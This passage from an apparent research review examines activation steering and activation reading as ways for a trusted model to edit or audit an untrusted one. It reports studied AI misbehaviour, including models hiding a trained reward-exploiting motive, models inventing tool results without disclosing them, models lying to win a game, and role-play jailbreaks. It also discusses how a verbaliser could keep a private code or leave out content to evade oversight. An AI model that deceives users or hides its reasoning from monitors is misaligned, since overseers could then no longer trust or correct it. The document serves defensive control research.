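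Researchers disagree about how much the method of calculating the direction matters. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets and used its weights as the direction. At every layer, this direction was almost the same as that of the difference between the sets' averages. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argues that averages are a poor source of steering vectors, and that vectors optimised directly to produce the behaviour steer better and damage the text less.

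The best layer has to be found by trial. Herbster and colleagues tried each of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Steering for honesty worked best around layer 26 and steering for compassion around layer 29. Beyond layer 30, adding the compassion vector at high strength made the text much less coherent, so a small error in choosing the layer can spoil an edit.

An editor can change the activations at every token, including those in the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates. Zavattari and colleagues edited the activations at one token just before the reply, which suited a single decision about whether to ask a question. Herbster and colleagues steered throughout the answer. They cite earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects a model's first few words, so a correction at the start may not last.

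Strength is the hardest setting to choose, because a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one may make the model produce nonsense. Herbster and colleagues scaled their vector so that $\alpha$ = 1 moved an activation by the difference between the average activations for honest and dishonest examples. They then chose the settings that gave the highest honesty score while keeping coherence at or above 90 percent of the unsteered, well-behaved model's.

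A stronger edit can also produce a different behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) pushed models away from their usual identity as an AI assistant. When they told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. After a moderate push, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Under the strongest pushes, Llama and Gemma models wrote mystical, poetic prose.

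Hewitt constructed a more extreme case, a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. These vectors came from a deliberate search, so they provide little evidence of how often such effects happen by accident. But they show that an editor cannot assume that a stronger edit will have more of the same effect, or that two edits that work separately will still work when combined.

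A trusted model could do all this preparation by writing the contrasting examples, testing layers and strengths, and grading the results. In the honesty study, a language model already did the grading. But plain addition also changes answers that were already fine, however good the preparation is. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector on every prompt, a small Qwen model declined to name two countries that use the euro.

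### Switching the edit on

Lee and colleagues' solution, conditional activation steering or CAST, uses a second vector as a switch. The behaviour vector $v$ still produces the refusal. The condition vector $c$ represents a kind of prompt, such as a harmful request, and the system adds $v$ only if the activation passes a test against $c$:

$$h \leftarrow h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\, \alpha v$$

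Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The function $f$ is 1 if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. The similarity works out as

$$\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

With the toy activation (2, 1, 5) and $c$ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), this is 2/5.48, or about 0.37. With a threshold of 0.3, the edit would switch on. (The published system also squashes the numbers in the projection before comparing, which changes the exact value.)

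To make a condition vector for harm, the researchers had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and contrasted them with harmless instructions. A search then found the layer and threshold that best separated the two groups, and which side of the threshold should turn the edit on. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, the edit turns on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048, so a low similarity can indicate a harmful prompt.

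Lee and colleagues tested seven models on new prompts, 450 harmful and 500 harmless. Conditional steering raised refusals of the harmful prompts and barely changed refusals of the harmless ones. Applying the same refusal vector unconditionally raised both. Most of their experiments take less than an hour to repeat.

Developers can also combine conditions into rules. They can make a model refuse if a prompt matches the vector for hate speech *or* the one for adult content, or reverse the comparison so that it refuses everything that is *not* about legal advice. A trusted model could assemble such rules from a set of tested conditions as the untrusted model's job changes. It could also replace the similarity test with its own verdict and leave the prepared refusal vector unchanged.

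Once the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step. That makes sense for a refusal, which should not turn into compliance halfway through. But for an agent on a long task, one false alarm affects everything that follows, so a trusted model would need a way to switch the edit off as well as on.

The switch can read the output of a feed-forward block, the $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ term in the formula for the residual stream, instead of the stream itself. Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026), in *Detecting What Queries Seek*, argue that the stream mixes too much information for reliable decisions about when to steer. Their method, FGAS, reduces the block's output to a few dimensions that separate harmful from harmless requests, then compares it with stored examples of each, called prototypes. Luo and colleagues report better defence against jailbreaks than earlier methods, with almost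 no loss on harmless tasks.

If a trusted model found a new kind of harmful request, it could add a prototype without changing the edit. But FGAS, like the harm condition in CAST, depends on what the user asks for. Detecting an untrusted model that sabotages a harmless request would require prototypes built from that model's behaviour instead.

### Scaling the edit for each token

A switch treats a borderline token the same as an obvious one. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, or DSAS, replaces the switch with a dial. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), who developed it at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, give each edited layer a small classifier that scores every token from 0 to 1. If $T(h)$ is the activation after the full edit and $g(h)$ is the score, the system uses

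$$h \leftarrow (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

If the full edit adds $\alpha v$, scaling it by the token's score $g(h)$ gives $h + g(h)\,\alpha v$. With $\alpha = 2$, the edit adds $1.8v$ for a token that scores 0.9 and $0.1v$ for a token that scores 0.05.

The classifier needs very little data. For an experiment on toxic language, the researchers trained it on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Nobody had labelled which words were toxic, so they averaged the activations over each sentence for training, then applied the classifier to single tokens.

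The table compares methods by the toxicity, in percent, of the models' answers to prompts designed to provoke toxic language. Each method could use any strength that raised perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of how badly a model predicts the text) by at most 5 percent and lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most 3 percent.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
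|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| Added vector, always on | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAST | 11.46 | 14.07 | 11.13 |
| Added vector, scaled by DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |

Scaling reduces toxicity here because it leaves most harmless tokens unchanged, which allows a stronger edit where the classifier finds a problem. On Gemma, CAST did much worse than a vector that was always applied. A switch that fails to turn on an edit when it is needed can do more harm than the side effects it prevents.

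DSAS outperforms CAST less consistently than the table suggests. On the larger Qwen model, the researchers also combined DSAS with two other kinds of edit, and both combinations left more toxicity (13.84 and 12.80 percent) than CAST did. Toxic language is also easy to target because it shows up in individual words.

In one qualitative example, the researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas and gave it the start of a story about an old man in a forest. The model broke off into a remark about programming when the steering vector was always on, but continued the story when they used DSAS, even at twice the strength.

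If the classifier learns nothing useful, its scores stay near 0.5 and every token gets the edit at about half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the system falls back to ordinary steering. A safety editor that failed this way would at least err on the side of caution, though it would make the untrusted model worse at ordinary work.

A trusted model is unlikely to be fast enough to score every token, but it could supply the labelled sentences and set the overall strength for each task. A strong model can already prepare an edit of this general kind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved a small Qwen model's mathematics by changing its weights, and *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the change is equivalent to steering along one direction with a strength that depends on the current activation.

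### Capping an activation

Activation capping drops the separate switch and lets the size of the projection decide. It holds the projection on one direction within a set range, and changes nothing if the projection is already there. Lu and colleagues use the rule

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

where $v$ is a direction of length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection of the activation on it, and $\tau$ is the limit.

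If $\tau$ = 3 and the projection is 2, then 2 − 3 = −1 is less than 0, so the minimum is −1. Subtracting −1 times $v$ is the same as adding $v$, which raises the projection to 3. If the projection is 5, then 5 − 3 = 2, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. For example, the activation (2, 1, 5) has a projection of 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the rule changes it to (2.6, 1.8, 5).

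Despite the name, this version of the rule sets a floor. Replacing the minimum with a maximum makes it a ceiling, which would lower a value of 5 to 3 and leave 2 unchanged. A developer can use a floor to keep a direction such as honesty present, or a ceiling to keep one such as reward hacking low.

Lu and colleagues capped a direction called the Assistant Axis, which measures how closely a model's behavior matches its usual behavior. To find it, they had a model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, with five prompts per role. They averaged the activations for each role, took the mean of these averages over the roles the model had fully adopted, and subtracted that mean from the average for the model's ordinary answers.

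They then capped two models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Capping a single layer was not enough to be useful, so they tried different blocks of neighbouring layers and different limits. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. For both models, the limit was the 25th percentile of the projections in the data they had used to map the roles.

The main test used 1,100 prompts that ask the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Without capping, such prompts drew harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the same questions came without the role. Capping cut the rate by nearly 60 percent. (Anthropic, which supported the research, gives the figure as roughly 50 percent in its own summary.)

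The capped models kept their scores on four benchmarks, which test instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Some settings raised a few scores slightly.

After a 60 percent cut from those starting rates, about 26 to 35 percent of the prompts would still work. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on their performance on these same prompts and benchmarks, so results on new ones would probably be somewhat worse. Capping would need other defences alongside it to protect against deliberate attacks.

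Capping may be better suited to models that go wrong without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to their usual persona when they helped with coding, but drifted away from it when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen began to encourage a user's belief that the two of them had discovered a new kind of mind. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping on, the model hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. This was one of a few chosen cases, and the replay kept the user's messages the same, whereas a real user would have reacted to the changed answers.

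### How often a cap acts

The published limit for capping is the 25th percentile, which Lu and colleagues report is also about the average for ordinary assistant answers. If ordinary tokens are spread evenly around that average, about half of them fall below the limit, and the cap edits them. This does not fit well with Anthropic's description of capping as a light touch that intervenes only when activations drift beyond their normal range.

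(It is odd that the average should lie so low. In most of the data the researchers had asked the model to play some other role, which ought to put ordinary answers near the top. But the number of ordinary tokens that the cap edits depends on where the limit sits among ordinary answers, whatever its percentile in the wider data.)

Most of these extra edits are probably small, since a token just below the limit moves only slightly. Based on the benchmark scores, they seem to have done little damage to the skills tested. Still, a developer who wants an editor to leave normal work alone should measure the share of tokens it changes rather than assume that a cap acts only in unusual cases.

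The axis also measures distance from the usual persona, not harm. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, though the demon gives more harmful answers. Requests for creative writing in a particular voice also cause drift, so a cap might make a good story duller. Conversely, a model that deceives its user in the calm voice of a helpful assistant might never trigger the cap.

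A trusted model could adjust the limit during the conversation, relaxing it for fiction and tightening it when a user seems vulnerable. The content of the user's latest message predicted between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next answer landed on the axis, which is some evidence that the trusted model could do this from the text alone. It could therefore read each message and set the limit before the untrusted model starts to reply.

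### Steering towards honesty

Honesty is closer to what a trusted model would protect. Herbster and colleagues built their training data by telling a model that it had made a specific mistake in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and then having a user ask about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differed only in a final instruction to tell the truth or to deflect. Fifty such scenarios were enough to find a direction for honesty.

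The study compares plain addition with two methods that act only on tokens whose projection $\rho$ falls below a threshold $m$, the point at which the classifier is undecided between honest and dishonest. One moves the token to a fixed target $s$ within the honest range. The other reflects it across the threshold, so that a token further below ends up further above:

$$h \leftarrow h + (s - \rho)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h \leftarrow h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,v$$

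In both formulas $v$ has length 1, and $\alpha = 1$ gives an exact mirror image. The table uses invented settings to show how each kind of edit changes three starting projections.

| Edit | Starts at 0 | Starts at 2 | Starts at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to every token | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Cap with a floor of 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| If below 3, move to a target of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| If below 3, reflect across 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

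All three methods in the study made models much more honest when a malicious prompt told them to deceive. Reflection best preserved the model's general ability. Plain addition lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself most in long conversations.

Moving tokens to a fixed target was nearly as good, except when the researchers steered Llama for honesty. In that case, the activations for ordinary questions were near or below the threshold, so the system moved harmless tokens all the way to the target. A cap set near the average of normal answers also edits harmless tokens, but the consequences are smaller because a cap or a reflection barely moves a token that is just under the threshold. If a trusted model can't set a threshold well away from ordinary activity, it should probably choose an edit that moves such tokens only slightly.

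Earlier studies had found steering weaker than prompting or fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues attribute this largely to poor training data and badly chosen layers. Their own steering direction also worked well in a setting other than the one that produced it. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6 to 81.2 percent with a fixed target and to 75.5 percent with reflection.

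In a version of the game Among Us, where hidden impostors win by lying to the crew, the researchers steered only the impostors. The crew's share of wins rose from 49 to 95 percent with a target and to 80 percent with reflection. The impostors had no explicit instructions to lie, but lying was a good way to win. This makes the result more relevant to an untrusted agent than a result from a model instructed to deceive.

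The most useful result for a trusted overseer is that an edit prepared on the original model still worked after the model was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning Llama on risky financial advice made it less honest in general and lowered its MASK score from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. Applying the direction from the original, well-behaved model raised the score to 79.4 percent with a target and 74.6 percent with reflection. A developer might therefore prepare an edit on a version it trusts and keep using it on later versions that it trusts less.

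This approach would not work with an unrelated trusted model, because its activations use different coordinates. Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also changes a model fairly little. Months of further training might shift the direction, so the developer would need to check it again for each new version.

During a task, a trusted model could turn on honesty steering when it matters most, such as just before the untrusted model reports what it has done. It could then ask about the step again and compare the two answers. Herbster and colleagues tried something similar with AuditBench, which contains models trained to hide a particular behaviour. An AI investigator that could steer these models towards honesty uncovered the behaviour in about 80 to 90 percent of cases, compared with about 40 percent for the original benchmark's honesty steering. Steering used this way helps with detection and can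 leave the untrusted model's actual work unedited.

### Using the model's own neurons

All the vectors so far came from examples that someone had to collect. A model also contains a large supply of ready-made ones. Each feed-forward block consists of many neurons, and each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly it is active:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i(h)\, w_i$$

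Here $a_i(h)$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is its output vector. Adding $\alpha w_i$ to the stream after the block has the same effect as raising that neuron's activity by $\alpha$. The model already adds multiples of these vectors to the stream, and an editor can use the same vectors to steer it.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked neurons using the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions of them, and readouts of what their output vectors represent. The chosen vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so the best combination may be a trained probe to detect harmful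 text and a neuron to edit the activations.

Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less, and its output vector kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. An editor might therefore be able to reuse a neuron's vector from one layer at another.

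A trusted model could respond quickly to a problem nobody had prepared for by searching the untrusted model's neurons for a suitable vector, because it wouldn't first have to collect examples, train anything or compose an edit from a description. It would still have to test the vector, especially one that combined several neurons, given Hewitt's result about sums.

Even a single neuron's label can be misleading. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel, but the automatic description of what activates it does not mention John. The neuron's activation is also negative in these cases, so it promotes "John" by adding its output vector with the sign reversed. An editor that added the vector without reversing it would push the model away from "John".

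## How a second model can choose the edit

A prepared steering vector only helps with a problem that somebody expected. To create an edit for a new problem, a trusted model has to find out what the untrusted model's activations represent, put a correction into words, and turn those words into a change to the activations. Researchers have built early tools for the first and last steps. An activation reader is a language model that describes another model's activations, or answers questions about them, in text. Other tools convert text into activations.

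This could help in cases like those Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without disclosing it. When they applied a reader to activations from the invented passage, some of its descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". A trusted model could rewrite such a description so that it describes an honest report of the tool's failure, then convert the new description into an edit. Bazzani and Mossing tested only the reading, but other researchers have tried the conversion.

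### Answering questions about activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) trained a reader, which they call a decoder, starting from a copy of the target model. The target in their main experiments was Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training the decoder required activations paired with correct answers. Because nobody can look up what an activation means, they produced activations whose content they already knew.

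The training prompts put an instruction, such as to imagine being a pirate, before an ordinary question about the colour of the sky. OpenAI's o1-preview model then wrote questions and answers about the resulting behaviour. For example, one might ask how the assistant will speak, with the answer "like a pirate". The training set has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas and 8,703 about information in the prompt.

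A decoder that receives the activations from the instruction itself can rely on simply recovering the instruction's words. So for part of the data, Pan and colleagues passed on only the activations from the ordinary question that followed. Attention still carries traces of the instruction into those activations.

The target model processes a prompt, and the system records its activations at layer 15, about halfway up. The decoder receives a row of dummy tokens followed by a question in English. At layer 0, the system replaces the dummy tokens' vectors with the recorded activations, and the decoder writes an answer. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. Pan and colleagues tried 25 combinations of layers, and reading from layer 15 and inserting at layer 0 generalised best. They suggest that the middle layers hold the richest meaning, and that inserting the activations at the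 bottom gives the decoder the most layers to process them.

To test how well the decoder reads activations, the researchers told the target model to pretend to be a famous person and gave the decoder only the activations from the user's messages. For comparison, GPT-4 read the whole conversation, including the replies. The decoder identified the persona more often than GPT-4 did, by 18.7 percentage points when all the candidates were scientists and by 2.7 points on an easier list. None of the personas had appeared in the decoder's training data.

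### Turning a desired answer into an edit

The same decoder can also produce an edit. Suppose a trusted model wants the answer to "Is the assistant biased?" to be "No". The decoder assigns that answer some probability, given the current activation. Because the decoder is a neural network, a computer can calculate how a small change to each number in the activation would alter that probability. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a small step along it makes the desired answer more likely:

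$$h \leftarrow h + \eta \, \nabla_h \log p_D(a \mid h, q)$$

Here $p_D$ is the probability that the decoder gives answer $a$ to question $q$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the gradient at the toy activation (2, 1, 5) is (−1, 0.5, 0), a step with $\eta$ = 0.2 changes the activation to (1.8, 1.1, 5). The system then recalculates the gradient and takes another step. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this edit depends on the current activation.

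The trusted model doesn't have to write the questions and answers. Pan and colleagues state the goal as an ordinary instruction, run it through the target model, and have the decoder answer 15 fixed questions about the assistant from the resulting activations. They use its answers as the desired answers, which keeps them similar to the decoder's training text.

The main test of control was to reduce stereotyping. It used pairs of sentences that differ by only a few words. In each pair, one sentence contains a stereotype, such as a claim about people who live in trailer parks or mansions. The table shows the average gap between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, and how often the stereotyped one gets the higher probability. If the model rated both sentences equally likely, the gap would be 0, and small random differences would put the second figure near 50 percent.

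| Method | Llama 3 8B: gap | Llama 3 8B: stereotype preferred | Gemma 3 4B: gap | Gemma 3 4B: stereotype preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 4.05 | 64.3% | 5.59 | 57.3% |
| Prompt asking for no bias | 3.95 | 67.9% | 8.44 | 50.8% |
| Training towards a steering vector | 4.38 | 61.5% | 7.88 | 56.9% |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased sentences | 4.61 | 64.5% | 5.28 | 58.3% |
| Training on preferred sentences (DPO) | 3.82 | 61.7% | 5.57 | 51.2% |
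| Decoder's gradient | 3.70 | 60.9% | 5.07 | 47.6% |

On Llama, the decoder's gradient was the only method that improved both measures by a statistically significant amount. The effect was small, though, and the method's lead over DPO was within the margins of error. On Gemma it gave the smallest gap, but its 47.6 percent is slightly further from an even split than DPO's 51.2 percent. More impressively, the decoder needed no examples of biased sentences, while DPO trained on examples much like those in the test.

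Pan and colleagues define the gradient as a change to the activation, but in practice they used it to train small additions to the target's weights in layers 0 to 15, because the model then takes much less compute to run. This alters the model before runtime, and the alteration applies to every prompt. A runtime version would have to take the gradient steps on the live activation, and the debiasing test doesn't show how well that would work.

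Optimising an edit against the decoder also carries a risk, because the gradient finds whatever change makes the decoder give the desired answer, and that change may not make the target behave well. With enough steps, the procedure could find an activation that the decoder decodes incorrectly. The check on the edit should therefore rely on something other than the decoder, such as the text the target then writes.

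### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A decoder only answers the questions it receives, so it is little help to an overseer when the right questions are unknown. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that instead writes an open-ended description of an activation, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

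The verbaliser, which writes the description, is a full copy of the target model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a special token, and the system replaces that token's usual vector with the activation. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the description, is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

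Untrained copies produce nonsense because a language model does not normally receive one of its own middle-layer activations as an input token. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many pieces of text, focusing on what a language model would need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries.

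After that, the two parts trained together without summaries. For each activation $h$, the verbaliser writes several descriptions $z$, and the reconstructor produces an estimate $R(z)$ from each. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning to write descriptions that lead to a small error, $\|h - R(z)\|^2$. The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error for the descriptions it receives. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

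$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|h - R(z)\|^2}{\text{average of } \|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The systems scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30 percent of the error from guessing the average.

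This objective doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could learn a private code in which "rabbit" stood for something else, and changing the word would then have an unpredictable effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change reduced the score only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean.

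### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The best-known edit of this kind concerns a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 received the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote the second line, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

The researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and the edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a difference, $\Delta$. They then rescaled it and added it to the real activation, at the line break only:

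$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \|h\| \, \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The factor $\|h\|$ makes the strength $\alpha$ relative to the length of the activation. Suppose the real activation is (2, 1, 5), which has length 5.48. The reconstructor turns the original description into (1.5, 0.4, 4) and the edited one into (0.9, 1.2, 4). The difference is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, the system adds 2.74 times this difference and gets (0.36, 3.19, 5).

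In this example, the reconstructor gets the third number wrong by 1 both times, so the error cancels in the subtraction. That is a good reason to add the difference rather than replace the activation with the edited reconstruction, which would keep all the reconstructor's errors. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points to a related problem: the reconstructed vector comes from a model reading a description inside a fixed prompt, rather than from a model partway through a poem. Subtraction should remove some of that mismatch too, since both reconstructions use the same prompt.

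At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat and another with its joke explained in brackets. An edit at strength 0.5 is also large, since it is half as long as the activation.

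They offer three possible explanations for the failures. The plan for the rhyme may act mainly at a layer other than the one they edited, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. Their other results give some support to the first explanation. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer at which earlier research had located the planning. An editor that always works at one layer will therefore fail to fix some problems, even when it describes them correctly.

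A verbaliser may describe activations better if it reads more layers. Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbaliser the activations from 28 layers, and it detected concepts they injected at an early layer more reliably than a verbaliser that read only layer 24. Their reconstructor still rebuilt only layer 24, so this improves the description more than the edit.

A second experiment comes closer to what a safety editor would do. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in the system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, then had the user ask for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at the last token of the reward instruction and added the resulting vector at that token. With this edit, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and it always answered with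 a number.

The rabbit edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector may simply have made that word more likely. In this experiment, by contrast, the edit changed what the model represented about the reward, which changed its answer. The setting is very fragile, though. Changing the size of the reward altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

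### Does the reading improve the edit?

These experiments don't show how much the edit depends on the description of the particular activation. A developer could instead give the reconstructor two general sentences, one about rabbits and one about mice, and subtract one reconstruction from the other.

*VERS* tested edits to descriptions on a larger scale. Its autoencoder describes Qwen3-1.7B's activations at paragraph breaks in the model's mathematical reasoning. The end of each description predicts what comes next, and each edit replaces that part. At 200 places where the model was about to write "Wait" and check its work, it began the next paragraph with an expression of doubt 96.5 percent of the time without an edit. An edit predicting that the solution would continue cut this to 74.2 percent, while a random vector of the same length cut it to 94.1 percent. At ordinary paragraph breaks,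 an edit predicting doubt raised the rate from 8.8 to 35.1 percent.

So the wording of an edit influences what happens next. But the replacement text was the same every time, and the study did not test whether hand-written sentences would have worked without the verbaliser. Five paraphrases of the same replacement gave directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754, so a trusted model that composes edits in words might have to try several phrasings or average over them.

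HyperSteer, which turns a written instruction into a steering vector, gives more direct evidence that access to activations helps. Sun and colleagues built its network from a copy of the target model with the later layers removed. The network processes an instruction, such as "write in C++ syntax". An attention module at each of its layers also uses the target's activations for the current prompt. A small final block turns the network's last activation into the steering vector, which the system adds to the target's residual stream at layer 20 for every token. Training adjusts the network so that the steered target produces example answers that follow the instruction.

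The researchers used about 16,000 instructions and compared three versions of the network. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they addressed the prompt, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. On Gemma 2 9B, with instructions the network had never seen, the version that received only the instruction scored 0.633. The version that also received the text of the prompt scored 0.760, and the version that used the target's activations instead of that text scored 0.934.

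Somewhat less than half of the improvement over the first version therefore came from knowing the prompt, which any text-based overseer would know. The rest came when the network was given the activations, but that version also had extra attention modules. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the three scores were 0.373, 0.480 and 0.608.

Putting the instruction in the prompt scored higher than HyperSteer on unseen instructions, with 1.091 on the larger model and 0.762 on the smaller one. HyperSteer matched prompting only on instructions from its training data. Its instructions came from labels for features inside Gemma and mostly concerned topics and styles. A safety editor would need to handle instructions such as "admit that the test failed", which may be harder to turn into a vector that works at every token.

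HyperSteer also doesn't diagnose the problem. The trusted model would need a diagnosis from another source, perhaps a probe or a reader, before it could write the instruction. Finding the cause can be the hard part. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal if a wrong answer was due to a misleading hint, and their improvements to the reader made no clear difference on this task. They suggest that the activations may hold little information about what the model would have done without the hint. An editor that can't tell whether a model is following a bad hint or is just confused may correct the wrong problem.

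In the autoencoder experiments, people also decided the content of the edits. The researchers chose the mouse and the penalty, and *VERS* used a fixed template. It would go further than these experiments to have a trusted model read a description, identify the fault and write the correction.

### Can a copy of the target be trusted?

The decoder in LatentQA, both parts of the autoencoder, and HyperSteer's network all begin as copies of the target model. If the target is untrusted, its copy starts out untrusted too. The developers can't assume that training the copy to read activations removed whatever worried them about the target.

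Still, a copy that only reads activations is in a much weaker position to deceive than the model it came from. A verbaliser receives a single vector and writes a few paragraphs. It has no tools and doesn't see the conversation, so it would have trouble working out when a false description would be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that training rewards the verbaliser for putting as much of the activation as possible into words, so it may report honestly even when the target would not.

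Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The researchers built an autoencoder from copies of this model and trained it only on general text. Its descriptions mentioned the concealed motive, in some cases even on ordinary prompts. An auditing agent with access to the autoencoder found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. So a copy of a model that conceals something can still reveal it. But the agent failed in most attempts, and nobody had trained the model to mislead a reader made from its own weights.

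A verbaliser could also leave out one rare subject and lose almost no reward, because the reward measures the average error over ordinary text. The reconstructions leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, so the descriptions could omit a lot. A better reconstruction also doesn't always come with a better description. Bazzani and Mossing found that reconstruction kept improving later in training while scores fell on two of their tests, one for the methods behind mathematical answers and the other for the period in which a book was written.

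A trusted model could reduce the risk of a private code by paraphrasing every description before editing it and sending it to the reconstructor. This would destroy any code that depended on particular wording. Paraphrasing can't restore what the verbaliser left out or remove details that a reader invents.

It seems best to treat the copies as instruments and reserve the word "trusted" for the model that reads the description and decides what to change. Developers can calibrate the copies by planting a known concept in the activations and checking whether the verbaliser's description includes it, or by composing edits for harmless behaviours and measuring whether the text changes as expected. These tests catch a poor instrument but offer less protection against one that fails only in rare and important cases.

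### Readers from an earlier, unrelated or weaker model

A developer could make the reader from a version of the untrusted model that predates the training that caused concern, instead of copying the current one. Anthropic already does something similar for practical reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually start their autoencoders from an early stage of a Claude model's later training. They report that the autoencoders transfer well to other versions, but they did not study this carefully.

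Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer more directly in *Activation Oracles*. They trained question-answering readers only on activations from the original versions of several models, then used the readers on fine-tuned versions. In one test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had a secret word that it would hint at but never state. The reader named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of examining the model's internals.

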